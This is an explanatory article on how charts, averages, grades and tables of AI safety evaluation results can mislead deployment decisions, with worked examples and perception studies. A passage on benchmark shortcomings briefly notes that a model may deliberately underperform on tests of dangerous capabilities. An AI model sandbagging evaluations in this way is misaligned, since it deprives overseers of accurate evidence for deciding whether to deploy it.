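# How the visual display of AI safety evaluations shapes deployment decisions

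## What safety evaluations report and who decides from them

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully, can be made to do so, or has dangerous capabilities. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes, academic groups and private firms run their own. The results inform deployment decisions, meaning decisions to release, buy, permit, restrict or start using a model. Few of the people who make these decisions read the model's test responses. Most see a chart, score, grade or table instead, and its form can change which model looks safer.

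An evaluation usually starts with a set of prompts, or with longer tasks in which the model uses software tools. Evaluators group these by hazard category, such as privacy violations or help with weapons. The model responds, and a judge (a person or another AI model) decides whether each response breaks the evaluation's safety standard. The violation rate is the share of responses that break it, so lower is safer. A model that gives 30 such responses to 1,000 privacy prompts has a violation rate of 3 percent in that category. Some evaluators instead publish a safety score, where higher is safer, so readers comparing reports have to check which measure each one uses.

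*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. The items fall into four hazard categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Because models may have seen public test questions in training, the team also changed the items' wording, register and framing, and added a follow-up that pressed the model to reconsider. Another version placed the request inside a simulated deployment with documents and a conversation history. Where a benchmark had no fixed answer key, two AI models scored the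 responses, and they agreed with human graders about as often as two humans agreed with each other.

Tests of dangerous capabilities often report whether a model has reached a capability threshold, instead of reporting a rate. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's or regulator's rules require further action. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. Such a finding may take weeks of expert testing, but most readers will see only the one-word classification.

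### The main forms of display

A table puts each result in its own cell, usually with a row for each hazard category and a column for each model. A radar chart, also called a spider or Kiviat chart, has one axis per category, arranged like the spokes of a wheel, and a line joins the model's values into a polygon. A composite score combines results on several measures into one number, usually as a weighted average. A grade is a label, such as "Good" or "B", that stands for a range of results. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives its grades in words.

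Publishers often mix these forms. Emmerson and colleagues built a dashboard in the form of a table, where each cell shows both a score out of 100 and one of fifteen grades from F- to A+. The top row gives a composite score. In the view they print, Anthropic's models score 73.5 overall, a B+, and 73.3 on cyber offence, a B.

### From test to decision

Several people handle a result before anyone acts on it. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and scored each one on every version of every item. They then had to choose what to report. They left the original wordings out of the final score, in case models had memorised them, and offered two ways to combine the rest. The average counts every altered version, while the worst case averages only the lowest score for each item. Three of the models have nearly identical averages but different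 worst-case scores, so the choice of rule affects how they compare.

| Model | Altered prompts | Simulated deployments | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.59 | 72.25 | 72.42 | 35.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.53 | 66.16 | 72.35 | 50.28 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 80.30 | 64.32 | 72.31 | 49.28 |

Llama has a slight lead on the average score but trails Gemma by more than 14 points on the worst-case score. Every model's score drops under the worst-case rule because the lowest of several scores cannot exceed their average, so only the size of the drop is informative. Llama's 37-point drop was the largest among the 18 models, which suggests that it often handled a request safely in one form and badly in another.

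Whoever reports an evaluation chooses what to report, then how to display it. The dashboard lets its user switch between the two figures, but a developer with room for one line in an announcement would have to pick one. The reader may spend ten seconds or an hour on the figure before making a decision that also depends on the model's price, speed and intended use.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends designing evaluations in the opposite direction, by identifying first the decision, then the threat that bears on it, then the capability that the threat would require, and last the threshold at which that capability becomes dangerous. Its running example is a decision-maker who must allow or refuse the deployment of a system that might enable programmers without security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. Unlike a general benchmark score, the result of such a test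 is tied to a specific decision. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) adds that the written report should explain how the limits of the evidence affect the proposed action and should allow "insufficient evidence" as an outcome, which a scale from F- to A+ does not.

Several kinds of people make decisions using safety evaluations. A developer's release board decides whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expect executives who may have limited technical background to make such decisions, so they favour visual over textual communication. A procurement officer compares vendors' models for a particular use, often from documents that the vendors wrote. A regulator decides which duties apply to a model and whether its developer has met them. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out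 in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models are classified as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The providers of those models must then run their own evaluations.

An individual user may never see a display. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models by test score. Five had little or no prior awareness of them, and seven chose models mainly on peers' recommendations. The sample is tiny and drawn largely from one university, but these researchers have far more reason than most people to look at model rankings.

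### How a display can mislead

Readers sometimes misread charts. *From Psychology Enabled Visualization to Visualization Enabled Psychology* (Borgo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people's accuracy differed systematically according to whether a chart encoded values as position, length, angle or area. A radar chart displays areas and angles, though the reader needs only the positions along the axes. Charts can also be drawn incorrectly. In the chart of deception results from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in 2025, the heights of the bars did not match the printed figures.

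An overall score can hide differences between developers even from someone who reads the display correctly. On the dashboard of Emmerson and colleagues, the developers xAI and Z.ai both receive a C+ overall, with scores of 59.6 and 59.3. Yet xAI's models score ten points higher on cyber offence, while Z.ai's score almost seven points higher on manipulation and five on loss of control. In a composite score like this, a good result on one measure offsets a bad result on another, which is called compensation. An agency that fears cyberattacks and an agency that fears propaganda campaigns ought to rank these two developers differently, but the overall grade doesn't help either agency do so. Setting a minimum level that a model must reach on a measure, whatever its other results, prevents compensation on that measure.

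Size, colour, order and headings affect what readers look at first and whether they read further, even when every result is on the page and correctly drawn. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and refers readers to the system card for the details. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. The details are disclosed, but readers have to open the system card to see them.

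No display can fix a bad test. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of AI benchmarks and sorted the complaints into nine groups. Many benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. For example, four widely used fairness tests left contested terms such as "stereotypes" undefined. Scores on several popular safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a more capable model can look safer while serious safety problems persist. The questions may have been in a model's training data, or a model may deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. One study covered by the review examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that no more than ten had repeated runs or a report of statistical significance.

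More recent work adds the software around the model to this list. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports tests of six models inside different scaffolds, the software that feeds a model its tasks and passes on its output. One scaffold, which splits a task into parts and delegates them, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. The study could not rule out zero reliability for a composite of its four safety benchmarks, and it warns against basing deployment decisions on a single composite. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that tests of accuracy through a programming interface do not measure how consistently the deployed product responds or whether its safety mechanisms hold.

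A single cell can have both kinds of fault. A human rater checked 96 of Emmerson and colleagues' altered items and found that 83 percent still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67 percent did in the manipulation category. The dashboard gives the manipulation scores to one decimal place, like all the others. A publisher can attach a warning to a weak test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

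### Reading, trusting and choosing

Reading accuracy is whether a person gets the values or the ranking right. Trust is how much the person relies on the result, and choice is what the person then does. Researchers often measure only reading accuracy and assume the other two follow, but a person can read a result correctly without relying on it or acting on it.

The clearest demonstration that a chart can affect people's estimates and decisions differently comes from an experiment unrelated to AI. *Evaluating Visualization Decision-Making with Cognitive Models*, by Bancilhon, Padilla and Ottley, describes a fantasy football experiment by Kale and colleagues. Participants saw charts of the points a team would score with and without a new player. They estimated how often out of 100 the team would do better with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million of game money for a better chance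 at a $3.17 million award. The charts that produced the least biased estimates did not produce the best decisions. Marking the average on one type of dot chart improved decisions when the scores varied little, but had no reliable effect on the bias of the estimates. Marking it on an animated chart made the estimates more biased but had no reliable effect on decisions.

How accurately people read a chart is sometimes related to what they decide from it. In a lottery experiment, Bancilhon and colleagues found that circles and triangles, shapes whose proportions people judge poorly, also led participants to make riskier bets. Experimenters can compare lottery bets by their expected value, but deployment decisions rarely have such a standard, since two sensible buyers may weigh the same hazard differently. It is therefore easier for an experimenter to record which model people choose than to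 determine whether they chose well.

People also use rankings they distrust. The researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed expressed deep distrust of leaderboard rankings, but those who knew the rankings still used them as a rough guide. Feeling that one understands a display is separate from trusting or using it. Of 21 people who explored the dashboard of Emmerson and colleagues, 20 reported that they understood what the score meant and only 10 that they understood what it does not represent, but nobody tested whether either group was right.

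Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of this chain. Calculation needs no participants and can establish what a display does to a given set of numbers, as with the three models above, but it can't show whether the display misleads anyone. A laboratory experiment assigns people to different displays at random and so can isolate the cause of a difference, but the participants are often volunteers with little at stake. Field studies follow real choices after a rating appears, such as a hospital grade or a restaurant's hygiene score. The stakes are real, but other things usually change at the same time, and it is an assumption that findings about hospitals apply to AI models. Researchers can also inspect published AI results to see what developers show, and interview people about what they believe they do with those results.

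### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that varied only the display of AI safety results and measured a real deployment decision. In the closest study, *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two AI models for a media company, once for describing photographs and once for subtitling speech. Participants first chose from short descriptions, then read about a real incident and one of two risk reports, after which they could change their choice. One report was the risk text from the models' ordinary documentation, and the other was structured, with a heat map of risks by use and a list of remedies.

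With the structured report, 82 percent of developers changed their choice, against 76 percent with the ordinary text, a difference of two people in a group of 38. Among designers the figures were 70 and 62 percent, a difference of three people. The number who switched in both conditions is far more striking. It is probably due in part to the incident that everyone read about and to the deliberate matching of the models, which left no right answer. Confidence fell after reading for developers and media professionals. It fell further with the structured report, but the difference between the reports was not statistically significant. The firmest result is that developers and designers explained their choice better with the structured report, as scored by three of the researchers. This still doesn't establish the effect of layout, because the structured report also contained different information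 and participants faced no consequences for their choice.

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) tested how a label affects the choice of an AI model, though the label disclosed energy use rather than safety. The study offered 365 people a choice between a large language model and a small, energy-efficient one, with or without the label. The label multiplied the odds of choosing the small model by more than 12. People who chose the small model then rated its quality lower and were less satisfied, although both options ran on the same underlying model. A label can therefore strongly affect which AI model people choose and can also affect their experience of it. It is unknown whether a safety label would have the same effects, because energy use does not directly cost the user anything, whereas a safety rating may look like information about the product's quality.

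Sadeghi and colleagues call for controlled experiments on how leaderboard design affects which model people choose. Barrett and colleagues propose testing visuals meant for executives before relying on them, including by randomised trial.

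## The same results as a radar chart, an average, a grade and a table

Until someone runs such an experiment, we can still calculate what each form of display does to a set of results. Consider two invented models tested on six hazard categories. Model A gives safe responses in 90 percent of tests on privacy, defamation and hate speech, but in only 30 percent of tests on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Model B gives safe responses in 60 percent of tests in every category. Both models average 60 percent, but Model A's lowest result is half of Model B's.

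Models A and B each lead in three categories, so neither dominates the other. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, a study by Thees, Müller and Templ of charts for comparing anonymised datasets, uses the standard definition, in which one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If one model dominated the other, every reasonable weighting would put it first. Since neither does, any display that puts one ahead does so because of a choice its designer made, such as the order of the axes, the weights or a cut-off.

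### Radar chart

On a radar chart with six categories, neighbouring axes are 60 degrees apart. Lines from the centre to the corners divide a model's polygon into six triangles. The area of each triangle is half the product of two neighbouring values, multiplied by the sine of the angle between them. For n measures with values v₁ to vₙ, the whole polygon therefore has this area:

Area = ½ × sin(360°/n) × (v₁v₂ + v₂v₃ + … + vₙv₁)

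Because the formula multiplies each value by its neighbours, the area depends on which categories are side by side. With 10 points as the unit of length, a triangle between two 90s has an area of 35.1, one between a 90 and a 30 has 11.7, and one between two 30s has 3.9. If Model A's three high values are adjacent, its polygon has an area of 101.3. If high and low values alternate, the area is 70.1. Model B's is 93.5 in any order, so the order of the axes determines which model has the larger polygon.

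Six categories can be arranged around a radar chart in 60 distinct orders if rotations and mirror images count as the same order. This follows from the formula (n−1)!/2 in *Multidimensional mechanics* (Porter and Niksiar, 2018). Model A has the larger polygon in 18 of these orders and the smaller one in the other 42. The twelve hazard categories of the AILuminate benchmark have almost 20 million orders.

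The designer can also reverse the result by plotting violation rates instead of safe responses. Model A's values become 10 and 70, Model B's become 40, and a larger polygon means a more dangerous model.

| Position of Model A's three strong categories | Number of orders | Safe responses: A | Safe responses: B | Violations: A | Violations: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adjacent | 18 | 101.3 | 93.5 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
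| Two adjacent, one apart | 36 | 85.7 | 93.5 | 33.8 | 41.6 |
| Alternating with the weak ones | 6 | 70.1 | 93.5 | 18.2 | 41.6 |

When the strong categories are adjacent, Model A looks safer on the chart of safe responses and more dangerous on the chart of violations. In the other orders, it looks more dangerous on the first chart and safer on the second. The difference in area between the two models' polygons is the same on both charts because the models have the same average, but a larger polygon suggests a safer model on the first chart and a more dangerous one on the second.

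Feldman (2013), in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*, objects to comparing polygons by area because moving the measures to different axes can reverse the ranking of two units, or change whether a unit appears to improve or decline over time. Suppose Model B is an update of Model A. The update shrinks the polygon from 101.3 to 93.5 if the strong categories are adjacent, but enlarges it from 70.1 to 93.5 if they alternate with the weak ones. A developer could therefore present the same update as a small decline or a large improvement. Leaving the polygon unfilled makes its area less prominent, but the outline still encloses the same area.

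Area also exaggerates differences in overall scores. Doubling every value quadruples the area, since each term in the formula is a product of two values. A model that responded safely in 30 percent of tests in every category would have an area of 23.4, a quarter of Model B's, although it responded safely half as often.

Some researchers who use radar area acknowledge that it depends on the order of the axes. *The Shape of Relations to Come*, on human behaviour and its surroundings, explains that its authors put coherence and complexity on opposite sides of one chart to get a symmetrical rhombus. Porter and Niksiar, who compare materials such as bone and tendon, instead always use the order that gives the largest total area across all the materials. This rule tends to place related properties next to each other, and it prevents authors from picking a convenient order case by case. For the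 two models, however, it would select an order that makes Model A look larger.

The scale of the axes also affects a radar chart's shape. When measures have different units, designers often rescale each axis so that 0 is the worst result in the comparison and 1 is the best. If the chart showed only Models A and B, Model A's 90s would become 1s and its 30s would become 0s. Model B's identical 60s would become three 0s and three 1s, so its results would no longer look even. If the categories alternated, neither polygon would have any area. Thees and colleagues note that rescaled axes also lose their original units, so the designer cannot mark a maximum acceptable risk on them. Safety results in percent do not need rescaling.

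*OrigamiPlot* (Lu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) presents software for a chart designed so that the order of its axes does not affect its area. An origami plot has an extra axis halfway between each pair of neighbouring axes, and each extra axis has a point at the same fixed distance from the centre. The outline connects each of a model's values to the fixed points on either side, forming a star. Because every value lies between two of these points, it adds the same area wherever its axis is placed.

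By default, the software sets the fixed distance at half the smallest value in the data, which is 15 points here. Both models' stars then have an area of 27.0, whatever the order of the axes. Doubling every value without moving the extra points would double the area, so the area no longer exaggerates differences in level either.

But the area now depends only on the sum of the values, so it shows the same thing as the average, and the two models tie again. In the comparison by Thees and colleagues, the original personal records were perfectly useful and had the highest disclosure risk. The star for those records still had an area of 0.51 out of a possible 1, about the average of five perfect scores and five zeros. Reordering the axes of an origami plot still changes its outline, though not its area. The fixed distance is also arbitrary, and the shorter it is, the thinner the spikes. Maarten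 Boers questioned in a letter whether the plot improves on the radar chart, and Duan, Tong and colleagues defended it in *The origami plot indeed improves the radar plot*. The plot does fix the fault that Feldman described, but its area doesn't help a buyer who is worried about Model A's 30s.

All of this matters only to the extent that readers judge a radar chart by its area, which is a question for perception experiments.

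### Average

High scores in some categories can offset a low score in another, so someone given only Model A's average of 60 cannot tell that the model is weak on weapons. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that compare countries, points out that the weights in an average are rates of exchange. With equal weights, a model can make up for ten more unsafe responses per hundred on weapons by giving ten fewer on privacy. Few people who choose equal weights would defend that exchange if asked about it directly.

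Some real models have profiles like Model A's. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports average safety scores across ten domains, ranging from 52.4 percent for Cohere's Command R to 86.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Command R's scores had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 30.2 points, close to Model A's 30. Twelve of the 20 models had a perfect score in at least one domain, so a high score in one domain was weak evidence about the others.

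*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compares 13 models' overall scores in extended conversations with each model's scores on the two risk mechanisms it handled worst. GLM-4-9B averaged 0.61 overall but −0.85 on its two worst mechanisms. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), the ranking of models changed from one risk category to another. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industry, notes that when two systems have equal scores, one may be badly calibrated when the evidence is poor, while the other often picks an acceptable but less useful action.

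Changing the weights can break the tie between Models A and B. Model B scores 60 under any weights. Model A scores 30 + 60w, where w is the share of the total weight given to privacy, defamation and hate speech, so Model A beats Model B whenever w exceeds one half. Model A scores 50 if weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm each count double, and 70 if the other three do instead.

The OECD handbook stresses that equal weighting is also a choice, and the way testers divide up the hazards can change the weights without anyone discussing them. Suppose the testers split weapons into chemical and biological weapons, and Model A scores 30 on both. Its average over seven categories drops to 55.7 while Model B's stays at 60, although neither model's behaviour has changed. Splitting privacy in two would instead raise Model A's average to 64.3.

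The handbook's example is an index of technological achievement that covers 23 countries and eight indicators. Finland came first, alone or tied, under all five weighting methods tried. Norway ranged from fifth to sixteenth, and Korea was fifth with equal weights but second when experts' pairwise comparisons set the weights. So the top rank can be stable while lower ranks depend on the weights, and a reader can't tell from a single set of scores which ranks are stable.

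Publishers can limit how much high results offset low ones by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root, instead of the usual arithmetic mean. Model A then scores 52 and Model B still scores 60. A developer also gains more by raising a low result than by raising a high one by the same amount. Raising Model A's result on weapons from 30 to 40 adds 2.6 points to its geometric mean, but raising privacy from 90 to 100 adds only 0.9. With the arithmetic mean, either improvement adds 1.7.

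The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, switched to the geometric mean in 2010. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the aim was to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes. A paper published by UNDP, the agency behind the index, describes the economist Sudhir Anand's objection that the same gain in life expectancy now adds more to the score of a rich, educated country than to that of a poor one. The objection also applies to safety scores averaged this way. The same improvement on self-harm, from the same starting point, would add more to the overall score of a model that already protects privacy well, though users at risk of self-harm would benefit no more from it.

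The geometric mean penalises Model A's weak categories as intended only if the publisher calculates it from rates of safe responses. The geometric mean of the violation rates is 26.5 for Model A and 40 for Model B, which puts Model A ahead because lower is safer.

The dashboard built by Emmerson and colleagues combines a model's safety score with its inverse capability (100 minus its capability score) in a weighted geometric mean. They reason that a capable model may do more damage. A slider sets the weights, from safety alone at one end to inverse capability alone at the other. If two models both score 60 on safety, but one scores 40 on capability and the other 60, they tie at the safety end. At the midpoint, the less capable model still scores 60 and the more capable one scores 49. A reader who sees only the final score would need to know the slider's position to know what it measures.

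Requiring a score of at least 50 in every category separates Models A and B without weights, since Model B passes and Model A fails on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The choice of 50 needs its own justification, because both models would pass at 25 and fail at 65. The result also shows little about how a model compares with others, because a model that scores 50 in every category passes, as Model B does, while one with a single 49 and five 95s fails. *ADMITBench* uses this kind of requirement when it does not let a convincing explanation override a failed safety check.

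The OECD handbook suggests another method for cases in which a gain on one measure should not offset a loss on another. In its basic form, it records only which model is ahead on each measure, not by how much. It cannot rank either of these two models above the other, because each is ahead on three measures.

### Grade

AILuminate, the benchmark from MLCommons, grades chat systems as Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent. Evaluators divide a system's violation rate by that of a reference system, and the ratio determines every grade except Excellent, which requires a violation rate of at most 0.1 percent (Ghosh, Luger et al., *AILuminate*, 2025).

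| Grade | Violation rate relative to the reference | If the reference rate is 2% | If the reference rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | Between 1% and 3% | Between 0.5% and 1.5% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to under 3 times | From 3% to under 6% | From 1.5% to under 3% |
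| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more | 3% or more |

MLCommons sets the reference using the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It takes the worse of their two violation rates, both overall and for each hazard, which guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn Good or better. The OECD handbook warns that a leader's result may be an unreliable outlier, and taking the worse rate gives some protection against this.

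With a reference rate of 2 percent, systems with violation rates of 1.1 and 2.9 percent both get "Good", although the second gives more than two and a half times as many violating responses. A system at 0.9 percent gets "Very Good", a full grade above the one at 1.1, although it is only 0.2 points better. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that measurement error alone can spread a system's result across more than one grade.

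The grade can change while the model stays the same. If the reference improves from 2 to 1 percent, a system that still violates the standard in 1.8 percent of responses falls from "Good" to "Fair". Ghosh and colleagues intend this effect. They expect the reference to improve and raise the general expectation of safety. But someone who compares an old grade with a new one may conclude that the model has become less safe. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* ties each official score to a release version of the benchmark, so a careful buyer would check the version before comparing grades.

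Emmerson and colleagues use fixed bands for their letter grades, so a model with an unchanged score keeps its letter. This suits a regulator who wants to know whether a model has improved. The drawback is that the letter stays the same even when most competitors have become much safer.

MLCommons gives each system a single top-level grade for nontechnical people who must decide whether to release, buy or permit it. A violation rate of 1.8 percent means little to someone who doesn't know what other systems achieve, so the grade compares the system with good existing ones. Ghosh and colleagues add grades for each hazard because different deployments have different risks. They chose accessible systems as the reference to show what careful safety tuning can achieve with widely available technology.

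These reasons justify using a grade for a quick comparison with the market. They are weaker support for a yes-or-no decision, which depends on whether a system is safe enough for a particular use. The MLCommons guide describes "Good" as a "competitive level of safety" in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" in the next. A system can match the best small open models and still be unsuitable for a crisis helpline. The guide also advises against relying on the benchmark alone, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cautions that a good result only means that the tests found no critical weakness.

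The top-level grade also lets good results in some categories offset a bad result in another, because it pools the responses from all twelve hazard categories. Suppose the reference rate is 2 percent overall and in each category, and a system violates the standard in 1 percent of responses in eleven categories and 13 percent in the twelfth. With 1,000 prompts per category, its overall rate is 2 percent and its grade is "Good", although its grade in the twelfth category is "Poor". Pooling also gives every violation the same weight, so a response that helps someone build a weapon counts as much as financial advice without a disclaimer.

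Models A and B have violation rates far above these examples. Against a 2 percent reference rate, both would be graded "Poor" overall and in every category, because the lowest band includes both 10 percent and 70 percent. Against a 22 percent reference rate, both would be "Fair" overall, but Model A would get "Very Good" in three categories and "Poor" in three, while Model B would get "Fair" in all six. The category grades therefore show a difference that the overall grade does not, provided that the reader looks at them and the reference rate is close enough to the models' rates.

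### Table

A table can show all twelve results and both averages. Here, bold type marks the better model in each row.

| Hazard category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | **90** | 60 |
| Defamation | **90** | 60 |
| Hate speech | **90** | 60 |
| Weapons | 30 | **60** |
| Cyberattacks | 30 | **60** |
| Self-harm | 30 | **60** |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

The drawback of a table is its length. With 20 models and ten domains, as in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation*, a table has 200 results, not counting averages. The European Commission's *Step 10*, a guide to presenting composite scores, calls tables comprehensive but possibly too detailed, and notes that they usually list countries from the highest rank to the lowest.

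Ranking models requires a rule even when every number is visible. In a longer table with one line per model, sorting by the average leaves Models A and B tied, and an alphabetical tiebreak would put Model A first. Sorting by each model's best result also puts Model A first, while sorting by the worst result or the result on weapons puts Model B first.

The order of the categories matters to anyone who doesn't read the whole table. A reader who stops after three rows of the table above has seen Model A lead by 30 points in each. If the rows were reversed, that reader would have seen Model B lead by the same margin.

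Choosing which numbers to put in bold is a further judgement. Bolding the better result in each row gives each model three bold numbers and makes them look evenly matched. Bolding every result above 80 gives Model A three bold numbers and Model B none. Bolding results below 50 as a warning also gives Model A three and Model B none, but these bold numbers count against Model A. Bolding the better result in each row also doesn't show the size of the lead. Model A would keep its three bold numbers if its 90s fell to 61, even though its average would drop to 45.5.

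The heatmap in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation* is a table whose cells are green for safer results and red for less safe ones. The averages are in the first row and column, so a reader who starts at the top left sees them before the results for any single domain. Thees and colleagues warn that a few large values can squeeze the rest into a narrow range of shades, which makes real differences among them hard to see.

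A table of separate results can still include symbols based on averages. Thees and colleagues put stars beside four methods in a heatmap of ten measures, five of risk and five of usefulness. The stars mark the methods that no other method dominates when compared on average risk and average usefulness. A reader who chooses among the starred methods is therefore relying on two averages, even though the heatmap shows all ten results.

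## Perception experiments on radar and bar charts

A reader can compare two models on a radar chart by the positions of the corners, the slopes of the sides or the areas of the polygons. People judge some of these much more accurately than others. In experiments on this question, participants judged plain shapes, invented councils or patient records, never AI safety results, so applying the findings to safety charts is an inference.

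### Position, length, angle and area

Cleveland and McGill, in *An experiment in graphical perception*, gave 127 people sheets showing dots, lines, angles and shapes. Each sheet had a standard object, and participants estimated the size of three others as a percentage of it. They judged positions along a scale most accurately, then lengths, then angles and slopes, and finally areas. School students, college students and technically trained professionals had similar errors.

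People judge positions along a common scale best and areas worst. On a radar chart, they judge positions when comparing two models' results on the same axis, but areas when comparing whole polygons.

Heer and Bostock later confirmed the ranking with online participants, but it describes an average person. Davis, Pu and colleagues found in *The Risks of Ranking* that many individuals differ from it. Each of their 109 participants made 1,200 judgments of bar, pie, stacked bar and bubble charts. Bar charts gave the best results on average, but 20 to 25 percent of participants consistently did better with another type. Fewer than 40 percent fitted the standard order, in which bar charts come first and pie charts second. Planning for the average can still work for a publisher with thousands of readers, but a release board of six may well include someone who reads another type of chart better.

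The ranking also depends on the task. Davis and colleagues cite earlier work in which it failed to predict how well people judge which of two quantities is larger or compare the averages of several values. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested accurate estimation and quick detection separately. Its 105 online participants estimated areas poorly. In the detection task, they saw 20 marks for a tenth of a second and had to say whether one was different. They were right 92 percent of the time when the odd mark differed in area and 80 percent when it differed in length, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. This was an easy version of the task, because participants knew which property to look for and all the other marks were identical. Readers may therefore notice quickly that one model's polygon is unusually small without being able to tell how much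 less safe the model is.

The curve that Lee and colleagues fitted to people's judgments of area implies that they would read a square covering 25 percent of the available area as about 56 percent, which is close to its side length of 50 percent of the maximum. Doubling every value on a radar chart quadruples the polygon's area, which exaggerates the difference. If readers judged polygons the same way as squares, their errors would offset much of this exaggeration.

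It would also shrink the effect of axis order on the comparison between Models A and B, the invented models with equal averages. If Model A's strong categories were side by side, its polygon would look only about 3 percent larger than Model B's, which few people would notice. If its strong and weak categories alternated, its polygon would look about 10 percent smaller. These figures are rough because the curve comes from single squares in a frame.

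Kiesel, Riehmann and Froehlich (2025), in *Rose Charts*, tested when people read rose charts by area and when they read them by length. A rose chart divides a circle into equal sectors and fills each one outwards from the centre. The 100 online participants saw rose charts with six sectors, only one filled, and bar charts with six bars. A sector filled to half its radius has a quarter of its area filled, and on average people read it as about 35 percent. Their answers followed area up to about 65 percent of the radius and then shifted towards length. They read the bar charts much more accurately.

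The largest relative errors were near the centre, where participants underestimated values below 20 percent by 60 to 80 percent of the true value. An error of that size would make a 10 percent violation rate look like 2 to 4 percent. A filled radar polygon also narrows towards the centre, so it may make low violation rates look too low, although Kiesel and colleagues did not test radar charts. They recommend using bar charts whenever possible and adding gridlines to any rose chart.

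### The police performance charts

Cleveland and McGill deliberately showed their shapes with little else on the page, and they did not know how much the surroundings would affect judgments of a real chart. On a radar chart, lines connect every value to its neighbours. The effect of surroundings became a more urgent question in the early 2000s, when the UK government published police performance as radar charts, at a reported cost of £70,000. Each force had five scores, including ones for investigating crime and using resources. A shaded pentagon marked the average of similar forces. Neither the radar charts nor the bar charts that the government added later had tick marks on their axes.

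In *Distortions of perceptual judgment in diagrammatic representations*, Peebles (2004) suspected that the angles at the corners of a radar chart would distort how readers judge distances. A radar chart without tick marks might have an effect similar to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in opposite directions.

Peebles tested this with 63 staff members and graduate students at the University of Huddersfield. Each person saw one type of chart (radar, bar or line) showing invented scores for local councils on five measures. The scores ran from 1 to 5 on a hidden scale from 0 to 6, and a line marked the average at 3. In each of 150 trials, participants saw the name of one measure and then a chart. They clicked one of 31 buttons to indicate how far the council was above or below average on that measure. Every value appeared with all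 15 pairs of neighbours. Peebles asked participants to answer quickly and accurately.

Neighbouring values affected how people read the value between them. The percentages in this table are values from the hidden scale, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Chart | True value | Neighbouring values | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 1 (16.7%) | 1 and 1 | 0.67 (11.2%) |
| Radar | 1 (16.7%) | 2 and 3 | 1.00 (16.7%) |
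| Bar | 5 (83.3%) | 1 and 1 | 5.07 (84.5%) |
| Bar | 5 (83.3%) | 4 and 4 | 4.69 (78.2%) |

The same value on the radar chart looked 5.5 points higher or lower depending on its neighbours. The bar chart did not prevent the effect, and the difference there was 6.3 points. Peebles chose these pairs because they show the effect clearly, and most of the other differences were smaller. Still, 5.5 points is more than Z.ai's lead over xAI on loss of control in the dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues, so a reader of an unmarked chart could miss a lead of that size.

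A plausible explanation for the distortion of the bars is that a tall bar looks taller beside short bars and shorter beside bars nearly as tall. Peebles did not find this pattern on the line chart, which has no bars to compare. He did not precisely explain the radar result. The readings did not simply rise with the neighbouring values, so we cannot predict from his data whether Model A's score of 30 on weapons would look better between two 90s or between two 30s.

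Participants were also slower with the radar chart, probably because it was less familiar. With all three charts, they were almost always right when the value was exactly average, since both the chart and the row of buttons marked that point. This suggests that a labelled scale would remove much of the distortion, but Peebles left testing tick marks to a later study.

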